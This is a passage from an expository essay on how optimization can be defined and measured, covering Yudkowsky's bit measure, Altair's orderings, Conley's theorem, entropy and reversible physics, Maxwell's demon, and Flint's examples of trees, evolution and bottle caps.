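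*Optimisation Measures* shows why a better formula is hard to find. It requires a measure to vary continuously, not depend on the arbitrary scale and zero point of utility, equal zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, rise with expected utility, and score a mixture of two actions as the average of their scores, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. Only expected utility, shifted so that the baseline scores zero and rescaled in some way, meets all these requirements.

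Scott Garrabrant's proposal, described in the same post, drops the requirement about mixtures. It measures the smallest change to the baseline that would achieve at least as much expected utility, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For example, an action that raises the probability of success from a baseline of 50% to 75% scores 0.21 bits. Under the formula as written in the post, guaranteed success would score infinitely many bits, whereas it scores one bit on Yudkowsky's measure.

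### Any outcome tops some ordering

Altair's framework accepts any ordering, so it has the triviality problem too. If the rotation rule takes a system from 2 to 5 and someone then ranks 5 first, the system scores 3 bits, the maximum for eight equally likely states. In a continuous system, a single state usually has probability zero, so ranking the final state first gives an infinite score.

Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, the formula allows for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, and by that mind's preferences the result would count as 30 bits of optimization.

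Every finite deterministic system has an ordering that all its trajectories climb, not just orderings tailored to single trajectories, as long as ties are allowed. In one such ordering, all the states on cycles tie for best, and every other state ranks higher the fewer steps it is from a cycle. The system rises at every step until it reaches a cycle. It cannot rise at every step of the cycle, because it returns to a state it has already left.

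### Conley's theorem

The mathematician Charles Conley proved a similar result for continuous systems in 1978. His theorem, as stated in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Razvan, 2000), is that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has a function that strictly falls along every trajectory outside the chain-recurrent set. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function. A flow is a system that changes continuously through time, and a metric space is a set with distances between its members. Compact means, roughly, that the space has no missing edges and that trajectories cannot run off to infinity.

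A state x is chain recurrent if one can leave it and return by following the rule with occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) gives the exact condition for a rule f that acts in steps. For every ε > 0, there must be a sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that begins and ends at x, in which each f(xₖ) is less than ε from xₖ₊₁. In a flow, some minimum time must pass between nudges, because otherwise they could add up to any movement.

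Every fixed point and cycle is chain recurrent, but other states can be too. Norton compares two rules on a circle, both with fixed points at the top and bottom. Under the first rule, points on both sides move up towards the top. Tiny nudges cannot bring them back down, so only the top and bottom are chain recurrent. Under the second rule, points move up the right side and down the left. A point can travel all the way round the circle with a tiny nudge past each fixed point, so every point is chain recurrent. Under this rule, no continuous function can fall along all the moving trajectories, because the top and bottom would each need a higher value than the other.

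Norton's full version of the theorem also covers rules that act in steps. In this version, the function can also be constant on each group of chain-recurrent states that small nudges connect, with a different value for each group. For the halving rule, only 0 is chain recurrent, and the number itself is a suitable function. For the rotation rule, every state is chain recurrent, so the function never changes. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, describes the theorem as a way to separate recurrent from transient behaviour, but warns that the recurrent part can still be extremely complicated.

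If we rank states as better when Conley's function is lower, every trajectory rises in that ordering while it is outside the chain-recurrent set. The theorem makes no assumptions about goals, and the function is built only from the system's attractors and the states outside their basins. Rising in some ordering therefore shows only that a system has transient behaviour.

A system can also converge without a continuous function that falls all along its path. In Milnor's example, a state moves round a circle in one direction and halts only at the top. This satisfies Flint's conditions, since the state reaches the top from every start and after every push. But every point on the circle is chain recurrent, because a nudge past the top sends the state round again, and no continuous function falls along the whole trip. Ranking states by how far they have left to travel still works as a discontinuous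 ordering, and Altair does not require continuity.

### Fixing the ordering in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the ordering before seeing the outcome. The probability of scoring k bits or more under the baseline is then at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the outcome of the rotation rule is equally likely to be any of the eight states, choosing state 5 as the target beforehand gives a score of 3 bits only one time in eight, but the score is always 3 bits if the target is chosen afterwards to match the outcome.

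An outcome is evidence of an optimizer only if it is more probable with an optimizer than without one, so a low probability under the baseline is not enough. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of someone who knows that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits has a probability of only 1/1,024 by chance, but it is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better.

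Choosing the ordering in advance also fails to exclude orderings based on knowledge of the rule. Someone who knows that the rotation rule starts at 2 can correctly name 5 as the target for three steps later. Requiring success from many starting states prevents this. It does not exclude Conley's function, which covers all starting states and is available before the system runs. The remedy therefore rules out lucky coincidences but still counts every predictable system that settles down as optimizing.

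### Penalizing complicated orderings

The other remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the ordering itself. Yudkowsky's test is whether describing a mind's goals and power shortens the total description of what happens. For the 30 coin tosses, naming the exact sequence as the goal takes about 30 bits and saves about 30 bits, so the total description is no shorter. A goal that stays the same over many observations has to be described only once and can save bits on each one.

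In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Altair makes the same argument with Bayes' theorem. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, while a coin that always lands heads is certain to do so. Even if only one coin in a thousand always landed heads, the odds after 20 heads would favour such a coin by about a thousand to one. The same reasoning doesn't favour a coin that is bound to produce a particular random-looking sequence, because there are so many possible coins of this kind that each deserves a tiny initial probability. Altair proposes to set these probabilities using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* similarly suggests that any goal attributed to a system should be simple in some background language.

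This remedy works well against orderings made up after the fact, but no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value can differ between programming languages by up to a constant. For a system with only eight states, the largest possible score is 3 bits, and the constant can exceed that.

It also detects regularity of any kind. "Lower is better" is a simple ordering for the halving rule, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives another simple ordering, in which a gas with higher entropy ranks better. Under that ordering, two separate gases in a container optimize by mixing. Altair regards the triviality problem as solved, and it largely is if the aim is to distinguish optimization from chance. Excluding the gas example requires a further condition.

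Yudkowsky would speak of optimization only when the result is easier to predict than the steps towards it. One can expect the chess computer Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves, but predicting where billiard balls will stop normally requires following every collision. The halving rule fails this test, since anyone can predict each step by dividing by two. Yudkowsky also sees no reason to say that a coin that always lands heads wants heads. Its target is very simple, but "it always lands heads" is a better description.

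### Where the agent enters

The test depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human's behaviour mechanically, without needing to mention goals. His formula, by contrast, requires only an ordering and a measure. He brings in an agent when he attributes the ordering to "the agent or optimization process", but he allows the ordering to be implicit, and he chose the word "process" partly to include natural selection. An apparent preference does not count if it is circular, as when one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first.

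Altair does not require the ordering to belong to an agent. He avoids the term "preference ordering" because it suggests an agent with the preference in mind, which he considers a special case. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page from Dovetail's site, likewise notes that a system can move up an ordering even if the system contains "no one" to judge what is better. The halving rule's 3 bits therefore require no agent in the system, although a person outside it still has to choose the ordering and the baseline.

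A definition of optimization that does not mention an agent can still depend on one through its choice of baseline. *Meaning & Agency* (2023), which a commenter on *Optimisation Measures* quotes, discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival. One might measure the friend's optimization by comparing the result with random turns at every junction. Yudkowsky's own expectations cannot serve as that baseline. Although each turn looks random to him, he expects a timely arrival whichever route the friend takes, because he believes the friend is competently trying to get there. The baseline has to leave out this belief and keep everything else, including the streets and the car, so whoever constructs it must already have identified the agent. Altair's formula avoids this requirement when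 the baseline is a uniform distribution or simple ignorance about the landscape, but not when it is supposed to describe what would have happened without the optimizer.

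## Entropy reduction and what reversible physics allows

Entropy gives a way to measure convergence without ranking the states. One starts with a probability distribution over starting states, lets the system run, and counts the bits of uncertainty that have disappeared:

entropy reduction = H(start) − H(end).

In a December 2025 post that grew out of work with Aram Ebtekar on the physics of information, Daniel C describes optimization as concentrating probability that was spread over many states onto a few. In chess, for example, a skilled player steers many of the possible middle-game positions towards ones in which the opponent's king is trapped. The halving rule also concentrates probability, reducing the entropy of a uniform starting distribution by 3 bits.

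The measure doesn't depend on which states the system reaches. A mirror image of the halving rule, which halves the distance to 7 and rounds it down, takes 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, and it also removes 3 bits. Similarly, a builder who reliably follows the wrong blueprint scores as well as one who follows the right one. Moving a system from a known state to a better one scores zero, since the entropy is zero before and after. Some goals also involve raising entropy, such as shuffling a pack of cards.

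### Adding a target distribution

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows how entropy reduction and preferences fit together. Let P be the distribution over states that a system produces, and u(x) the utility of state x. The utilities define a second distribution,

Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all states. Averaging the description length of x under Q, −log₂ Q(x) bits, over P gives

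log₂ Z − expected utility = H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. Z does not depend on what the system does, so each unit of expected utility gained takes one bit off the right-hand side. The system can gain it by making the state more predictable, by making P more like Q, or by giving up some of one for more of the other.

For example, suppose each state from 0 to 7 has a utility of minus its own number.

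| Distribution P | Entropy H(P) | Divergence D(P‖Q) | Sum | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 3 | 1.494 | 4.494 | −3.5 |
| Halving rule, one step | 2 | 0.494 | 2.494 | −1.5 |
| Halving rule, two steps | 1 | 0.494 | 1.494 | −0.5 |
| Halving rule, three steps | 0 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0 |
| Mirror rule, three steps | 0 | 7.994 | 7.994 | −7 |

The two rules end with the same entropy, so the whole difference between them comes from the divergence. In the halving rule's last step, the divergence rises by half a bit because Q gives state 0 a probability of only about one half, and a system that is certainly at 0 resembles Q less than one that may be at 1. Entropy falls by a full bit in the same step, so the sum of entropy and divergence still falls.

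Wentworth is most interested in cases where the entropy cannot change, as in thermodynamics. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as making the world's distribution as close as possible to Q. He adds that one can always describe a problem so that its entropy is fixed. Suppose someone chooses whether a coin or a die determines an outcome. The die makes the outcome less predictable. But if both are thrown regardless of the choice, and the description of the world includes both results, its entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, either way. Whether a choice reduces entropy therefore depends on how much of the world the description includes.

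The formula does not require a separate optimizer. Wentworth notes that P could change over time in a dynamical system, as long as the expected description length keeps falling. But Q, like an ordering, has to be fixed in advance to avoid the triviality problem.

### Why a closed system has no attractor

The fundamental laws of classical mechanics are reversible, like the rotation rule, so two different states never lead to the same state and entropy stays constant. This is a problem for any definition based on many states converging to few.

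The continuous version of this fact is Liouville's theorem. The state of N particles consists of 6N numbers, their positions and momenta, and phase space is the set of all such states. In a Hamiltonian system, the total energy as a function of these numbers determines the motion. By Liouville's theorem, this motion preserves the volume of any region of phase space, however much the region's shape changes. Ebtekar and Hutter note in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) that the entropy of a distribution over exact states therefore never changes either.

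*Jaynes on Entropy*, a blog post about the physicist E. T. Jaynes, applies this to machines. If a process reliably takes every state fitting description A to some state fitting description B, then B must cover at least as much volume as A. A closed Hamiltonian system therefore cannot move a region of phase space into a smaller one and keep it there. The only exceptions have zero volume, such as a ball with exactly enough speed to stop on a summit, and the slightest push disrupts them.

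A ball that comes to rest in a valley seems to break this rule only if the ground and the air are left out. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, and the molecules around it move slightly differently depending on where it started. The heat adds far more entropy to the surroundings than is lost by narrowing down the ball's position. A 1-kilogram ball that descends 10 metres releases 98 joules. At 300 kelvin, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 0.33 joules per kelvin, or 3.4 × 10²² bits. Locating the ball to the nearest millimetre in a valley 100 metres square takes only 33 bits.

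### How entropy can rise

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase, whereas Liouville's theorem implies that it stays constant. The two are compatible because Liouville's theorem applies to the exact description of the system, while the second law applies to a coarse one that divides phase space into cells and records only which cell the system is in. As the system evolves, a compact region of states keeps its volume but stretches into thin threads that pass through more and more cells, so someone who knows only the cells becomes less certain of the system's state.

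To get a second law from this, Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the coarse description is Markovian, which means that the present cell determines the probabilities of the next one and earlier cells add nothing. Which physical systems satisfy this, even approximately, is an open problem. Where it holds, the following quantity never falls:

H = Σ p(c) log₂ (v(c)/p(c)),

where p(c) is the probability of cell c and v(c) its volume.

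The volumes matter because uncertainty about the cell can fall while this total rises. Suppose eight states form two cells, one with a single state and one with seven, and the system is equally likely to start in either cell. After thorough mixing, it is in the larger cell with probability 7/8. Uncertainty about the cell has dropped from 1 bit to 0.54, but the full entropy has risen from 2.40 bits to 3. In the same way, gas released anywhere in a box spreads out until its temperature and pressure are the same throughout. Described by temperature and pressure, the gas converges to a single point, which can happen only because that point corresponds to nearly all of the possible arrangements of the molecules.

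Convergence is thus possible in a coarse description. It is also possible in one part of a closed system, at least for a time.

### A reversible halving rule

The ordinary halving rule deletes the last binary digit of x. Storing that digit can make the rule reversible. The three digits of x, followed by three memory digits that start as 000, form a ring. At each step, every digit moves one place to the right, and the last memory digit moves to the front of x. The table shows the steps starting from x = 5. The entropies assume that all eight starting values of x are equally likely.

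| Step | Digits of x | Memory | Value of x | Entropy of x | Entropy of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 000 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 010 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 001 | 010 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 000 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 010 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 010 | 001 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 101 | 000 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

For the first three steps, x behaves as it does under the ordinary halving rule. But the memory gains every bit that x loses, so the entropy of the whole ring is always 3 bits. After three steps the memory contains the original value of x, and after six the ring returns to its initial state.

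The halving requires blank memory. If the memory starts with three random digits, each step replaces a random digit of x with another random digit, so the entropy of x stays at 3 bits. If only one memory digit is random, x can lose at most 2 bits.

Unlike the ordinary rule, the ring does not recover from disturbances. If someone resets x to 5 after the third step, the ring holds 101101, and x cycles through 5, 6 and 3 without reaching 0. The memory is already full, so correcting the disturbance would require more blank digits. A builder who keeps replacing walls likewise needs a fresh supply of food for each repair.

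A longer memory delays the return to the starting state. With 100 blank digits, x stays at 0 from step 3 to step 100, and the starting state comes back at step 103. Someone who watched only x for the first 100 steps would have no reason to think the rule was reversible.

### Where the entropy can go

Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it optimizes, and the rest of the environment, then lists three ways to lower the subsystem's entropy without lowering total entropy.

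The agent can release waste heat into the environment. There is no agent in the ball example, but the ball's entropy falls by about 33 bits while the warming of the ground raises the ground's entropy by more than that.

Alternatively, the agent can absorb the entropy into its own memory by measuring the subsystem. The standard example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a small door between two halves of a box of gas. It opens the door for molecules coming from the left and closes it to those coming from the right, until all the gas is on the right. A molecule now on the right may have started on either side, and the gas no longer shows which. Since the laws are reversible, the present state of the whole system must still determine the past, so the demon's memory must hold the information missing from the gas. The reversible halving rule works the same way.

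The demon's memory eventually fills up. To clear it, the demon must transfer the entropy to the environment. By Landauer's principle, erasing each bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The remaining method uses information that the agent already has. The mutual information between an agent A and a subsystem S is

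I(A;S) = H(A) + H(S) − H(A,S),

the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the agent's memory contains a copy of x, it can use the copy to set x to zero by flipping each digit of x wherever the memory has a 1. This step is reversible, because doing it again restores x. Daniel C points out that the demon's work can be split into copying and clearing:

| Stage | Entropy of x | Entropy of memory | Mutual information | Joint entropy |
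|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank memory | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Memory copies x | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory clears x | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Copying x uses up the blank memory and leaves x as uncertain as before. Clearing x then takes no more blank memory, but it uses up the mutual information between x and the copy. If the memory had contained an unrelated random number, flipping the digits of x would have replaced one random number with another. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on how much such information can help a controller.

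The boundary between these methods depends on what counts as the agent. The agent has measured x if the ring's three extra digits belong to it, and has released waste heat if they belong to the surroundings, though the rule is the same in both cases. Daniel C describes each method as something an agent does, but the arithmetic shows only that any optimization must move entropy somewhere. It can't be used to tell whether an agent is doing the optimizing.

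### The entropy of a single state

Shannon entropy is calculated from a probability distribution, and it is not obvious whose distribution to use. The free space in a demon's memory limits how much more gas the demon can sort. If an observer becomes more certain of what the memory contains, the memory's calculated entropy falls, which would suggest that the demon can now do more work. Daniel C finds this puzzling, because the demon's abilities should not depend on the observer's beliefs.

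He therefore prefers algorithmic entropy, which the computer scientist Péter Gács defined for individual states. In Ebtekar and Hutter's notation, the entropy of cell x is

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x (the length of its shortest program), and π(x) is the cell's volume. When all cells have the same volume, only K(x) matters. A gas with every molecule in one place has low entropy because a short program can print the same coordinates over and over.

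Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterwards, the robot can do either a full charge's worth of work or none. An observer who cannot see the coin assigns equal probability to a full battery and an empty one, so a calculation from Shannon's entropy gives the average, about half a charge. Algorithmic entropy gives the correct figure for the battery's actual state. For something like a gas in equilibrium, the two entropies nearly always agree, because the distribution has a short description and almost all of its states are typical of it.

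The demon can free memory by compressing its contents, but only if they have a pattern. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, so compressing them frees almost the whole memory. Patterns in the gas help too, because they reduce both the memory needed to record the gas and the knowledge needed to clear that memory. Waste heat can also be compressed before release, but not after it mixes with the surroundings and loses its pattern.

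Daniel C then explains why beliefs seemed to matter. An observer who learns the contents of the demon's memory stores that knowledge in their brain, which now shares information with the memory. The observer could use that shared information to help clear the memory, just as a copy of x can be used to clear x. The demon's own state hasn't changed, but the demon and the observer together can do more than the demon can alone.

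Under the Markov assumption, algorithmic entropy obeys a statistical second law. The probability that it falls by more than k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, apart from a constant and a correction for the time elapsed, so large decreases are extremely rare, though small ones can happen.

Any program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most the program's length, but K(x) is uncomputable because it is usually impossible to rule out a much shorter program. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a physical entropy must have the same limitation. Suppose a computer could confirm that particular states had high entropy under some other measure. A short program could then search for such a state x and generate it whenever needed. Given a copy of x, the program could make a second copy, use it to clear the first, and then run backwards to remove the second. The measured entropy would fall from a high value to nearly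 zero with no increase anywhere else, so the measure would not obey a second law.

K(x) can differ between two computers by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one imitate the other. Ebtekar and Hutter pessimistically suppose that this program takes up 12 gibibytes, and find that the difference is still less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. They exclude machines designed with some complicated state built in, but say they have not yet made this restriction rigorous.

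Such a difference, 12 gibibytes or about 10¹¹ bits, is negligible beside the 0.33 joules per kelvin that the ball adds to its surroundings, but it is far larger than the 33 bits that the ball's position accounts for. Algorithmic entropy is therefore close to objective for engines and batteries, but not for most of the scores that people use to compare optimizers. Like Shannon's entropy, it also has the fault of not depending on whether anyone would want the state.

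### The universe as a whole

Flint argues that the universe is not an optimizing system, even though it appears to move from many possible states towards thermodynamic equilibrium. Almost every possible arrangement of its matter and energy is already close to maximum entropy, and arrangements with stars and galaxies are rare exceptions, so the target set would contain nearly the whole basin. He allows that one might instead call the universe an extremely weak optimizing system. If equilibrium states made up 99.9% of all states, for example, reaching them would amount to 0.0014 bits of optimization.

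The same argument excludes two gases mixing in a container, which optimize under an ordering that ranks higher entropy as better. But the argument relies on measuring sets by volume. If we instead counted descriptions in terms of temperature and pressure, equilibrium would be one description among a great many, and the universe would look like a strong optimizer.

Equilibrium is not strictly an attractor either. Henri Poincaré proved that if a system preserves volume and has only a finite volume available, almost every state eventually returns arbitrarily close to where it began. This happens because the region around a starting state keeps its size as it moves, and a finite space cannot hold infinitely many separate copies of it, so two copies must overlap. Running the reversible rule backwards from that overlap shows that the region also overlaps its own starting position. A ring of six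 digits returns after six steps, but a rule that passed through every state of 100 binary digits would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps to return, or about 40 billion years at a trillion steps per second, and a gas has vastly more states than that.

Some systems are also ergodic, meaning that over the long run they spend time in each region in proportion to its volume. The rotation rule, for example, spends an eighth of its time at 5 wherever it starts. An ergodic system can visit a small target set but cannot remain there. *Defining optimization* infers that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory, because physical systems are often ergodic yet clearly contain things that optimize.

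### What Flint's two amendments repair

Closed systems eventually run down, but Flint does not consider this a serious problem, since engineers say a thermostat holds a house at a steady temperature without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He offers two amendments to the definition, a time limit or an outside power source, but they do not fix the same problems.

A time limit deals with decay but not with Liouville's theorem, which applies from the first moment. If every state in the basin is in the target set at time T, the target set cannot have a smaller volume than the basin. On the ring, eight starting states with blank memory lead to eight states in which x is 0. In the sealed chamber, the final states have a finished house, warmer air and less food, and they occupy at least as much of phase space as the starting states. The house is a small target only if one ignores some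 of the detail, for instance by tracking the planks but not the air molecules. Flint wants the system to include everything involved in the optimization, but he has to leave part of it out when he compares sizes.

An outside power source removes the obstacle because the system is no longer closed. If someone supplies the ring with a blank digit at every step and takes a used one away, x follows the ordinary halving rule indefinitely and returns to 0 after any disturbance. Both the supply and the removal are necessary. Similarly, a building site that received electricity but could not release heat would grow hotter until the builders died.

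## The argument that optimization needs no agent, and its counterexamples

A building site needs energy and a way to lose heat, and so does a growing tree. But the tree has no blueprint, and nobody inside it wants a finished tree. Flint uses trees to separate optimization from agents, and his case comes to this:

1. A system optimizes if it tends, despite disturbance, from a large basin to a small target set.
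2. A growing tree does this.
3. Nothing in a growing tree intends the result.

So a system can optimize without containing an agent, provided that an agent must at least intend something. One example is enough to establish this, so the conclusion would still hold even if some systems, such as solvers that take no steps towards the answer, optimized in another way.

*The ground of optimization* sorts systems into three tiers. Flint starts from Eric Drexler's observation that the most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents. A neural network that identifies faces is in the lowest tier because it is intelligent but does not optimize in Flint's sense. A tree is in the middle tier because it optimizes without being an agent. The top tier contains systems that are also agents, such as a robot that tries to move a ball to a chosen place.

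### A tree in a sealed box

Flint imagines a sealed cube with 100-metre sides, containing fertile soil at the bottom, air above it and a single tree. A state is an arrangement of all the atoms in the cube. Almost all arrangements are a uniform gas. A tiny fraction contain soil, and an even smaller fraction contain a living tree.

The target set is every arrangement of atoms in which the tree has reached its maximum size, with as many branches and leaves as the soil, the air and its biology can support. Trees cannot grow indefinitely because they have to move sugars up and down the trunk. The branches can divide in many patterns, so the target set has many members, but it is still tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms. The basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, including a seed in the ground.

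If someone moves the soil around, strips off leaves or saws off a branch, the tree will keep growing towards its full size, though perhaps into a different shape. Flint adds that a tree cut at the base of its trunk will sprout a new trunk. This is true of willows and hazels, but felling kills most pines. A pine therefore has a smaller basin of attraction than a willow, though it still meets the definition.

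The tree example needs both of Flint's amendments. The box has to admit light, or the tree will starve, and the analysis has to stop before the tree dies of old age. With those amendments, it is hard to dispute that the tree converges robustly. Flint wrote in 2020 that no man-made system could gather and use resources as flexibly as a tree in as many environments, or recover from comparable damage.

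### Evolution

Yudkowsky had already described natural selection, which favours whatever replicates more efficiently, as optimization without a mind. His *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) treats natural selection and human intelligence as special cases of optimization, because both hit very small targets in a large space of possibilities. He regards this description as an approximation, since neither people nor evolution has consistent preferences.

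Eliezer Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) explains how natural selection works without anyone choosing. A gene for a better rattle spreads among rattlesnakes if the rattle causes the snakes to leave more copies of that gene, perhaps because predators avoid them. Nothing compares possible snakes and picks the best. The results also suggest that nobody planned them. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves, which leaves a blind spot where they pass through the retina. No single mutation can turn the whole retina round as an engineer could, and a half-turned retina would leave the animal blind. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out, because a gene that prevented this would leave no more copies of itself.

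The simplest case of selection fits Flint's definition exactly. Suppose a large population has two variants of a gene, and one always leaves 1% more copies per generation than the other. If p is its share of the population, then

p/(1 − p) → 1.01 × p/(1 − p)

in each generation. It takes about 1,390 generations for the fitter variant to go from 0.1% of the population to 99.9%. If someone then removes carriers until only 1% of the population has it, it returns to 99.9% in about 1,160 generations. The basin is every share above zero, and the target set is the narrow range near 100%.

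Evolution as a whole fits less well, because the traits that give an advantage rarely stay the same. Foxes that catch more rabbits change which rabbit genes do best, and faster rabbits do the same for foxes. Yudkowsky says there are as many evolutions as breeding populations, and that they often work against one another. One commenter on Flint's essay proposed a single target set for the whole planet, the arrangements in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. A predator that eats all its prey dies out too, so life would tend towards such a balance. But a stable world of bacteria would meet this target just as well as one with foxes, so the target leaves out the intricate design that makes people call evolution an optimizer. Yudkowsky's measure captures that design, because a random arrangement of the same atoms would almost never make a fox.

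In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair similarly notes that evolution is extremely decentralized and has no target written down anywhere, but it clearly differs from the ordinary random chemistry of a planet's surface.

### Whether a ball in a valley is too easy

Yudkowsky compares natural selection to water flowing downhill to stress that selection is not kind. The comparison also suggests an objection to Flint's definition. If convergence is enough for optimization, then water running into a lake and a ball rolling into a valley are optimizing too, and many people would conclude that the definition is too broad.

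Flint accepts the ball as a weak case of optimization. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone changes its position or speed, but not if they turn it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. Flint sees a continuous range between the two systems, with no sharp line where optimization begins.

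Dovetail's researchers also count simple attractors as optimizers, which they describe in *Defining optimization* as biting a bullet. Altair uses two space examples to show what the researchers think these simple cases lack. A probe rolls to the bottom of a crater almost regardless of what is inside it, whereas a rocket needs a very particular structure even to leave the ground. The rocket's result is more impressive, but Altair counts both as optimizing systems.

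Others would exclude the ball by requiring a surprising result. Yudkowsky's test in *Measuring Optimization Power* requires the outcome to be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This excludes a ball in a smooth bowl, because its whole path is easy to calculate. But a ball that bounces down a rocky slope into a pit passes the test, because we can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. The test thus depends on how rough the ground is, which seems irrelevant to whether anything is optimizing.

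It would also be odd if learning how something works stopped it from optimizing. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considers a program that plays provably perfect checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for the game, even though its moves are as fixed as the course of water running downhill. Another suggests that a program searching for the best route through a maze might count as an optimizer because we can often predict where it will finish better than which way it will turn at a given junction, but is unsure whether this really separates it from the checkers program.

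A sceptic commenting on Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) goes further and says that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand the mechanism. The sceptic's example is a pot of boiling water, where bubbles appear, grow, split, merge and vanish, and someone who knew no physics might take them for living things. A reply gives the counterexample of UCB, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it has to estimate. Someone can understand every step of UCB and build a copy, and it still seems to be an optimization algorithm.

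Requiring that the result be hard to reach is more promising, but the size of the target doesn't measure difficulty. Another participant in the 2008 discussion compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet writing a good song is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky answers that the first task looks easy only because people see the solution at once. A solver that guessed at random would be less likely to succeed at the first task than at the second. Difficulty therefore depends on the search method as well as the target.

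A satisfactory way to exclude the ball would narrow the definition, but it wouldn't show that optimization needs an agent unless it also excluded trees and evolution. One proposal in the comments on Filan's post requires an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two possible responses, and respond in ways that tend to improve some quantity. A ball fails this test because it senses nothing, but a tree arguably passes, since it bends towards light and sends roots towards water. The ball is therefore an objection to the definition in the first step of the argument, but not to the conclusion that optimization needs no agent.

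### The bottle cap

Filan's post is about a different definition, in which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. He attributes definitions of this type to Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. His counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

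Filan admits that the cap example is not very compelling against Yudkowsky, who would not call the cap an optimizer because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply. But Filan is uneasy with this defence, because he thinks a system should still count as an optimizer if it pursues something badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code. He therefore adds the example of his liver. It is complex, and he could not earn money without it, but it does not optimize his bank balance.

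The comparison with absence can also miss real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose Filan is playing Go well and trying to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by this test he is not optimizing for victory. A commenter replies that if Filan only wanted his side to win, not handing over to Shin would be a shortcoming, and that he may instead be optimizing to win by himself. But Filan does not know that Shin is there, and it would be strange if Shin's arrival changed what Filan was doing. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer, at least against a weaker opponent.

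Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle is not an optimizing system. The target set, all the arrangements with the water inside, is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back. He says these are the same point, because if molecules did return from outside, the basin would be larger than the target set.

The confinement rule, which keeps states 0 to 3 and 4 to 7 in separate cycles, shows that he is right. If states 0 to 3 represent water inside the bottle and 4 to 7 represent water outside, water that starts outside never gets in. The basin of the inside states therefore contains only those states, and a system moved from state 2 to state 6 never returns.

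A small change makes the rule converge. States 0 to 3 still cycle, but 4, 5, 6 and 7 now go to 0, 1, 2 and 3. This is like putting a funnel in the neck of the bottle, where states 4 to 7 represent the water in the funnel.

| | Capped bottle (confinement rule) | Bottle with funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Starts that end in 0–3 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| After someone moves the state from 2 to 6 | stays in 4–7 | back in 0–3 after one step |
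| Entropy after one step, uniform start | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The basin is now twice as large as the target set, and the system recovers from the disturbance. A real funnel can be much wider than the bottle, so the target set can be an arbitrarily small share of the basin. Neither of Flint's reasons applies to the funnel, yet the funnel, like the cap, is a rigid object that has no goal.

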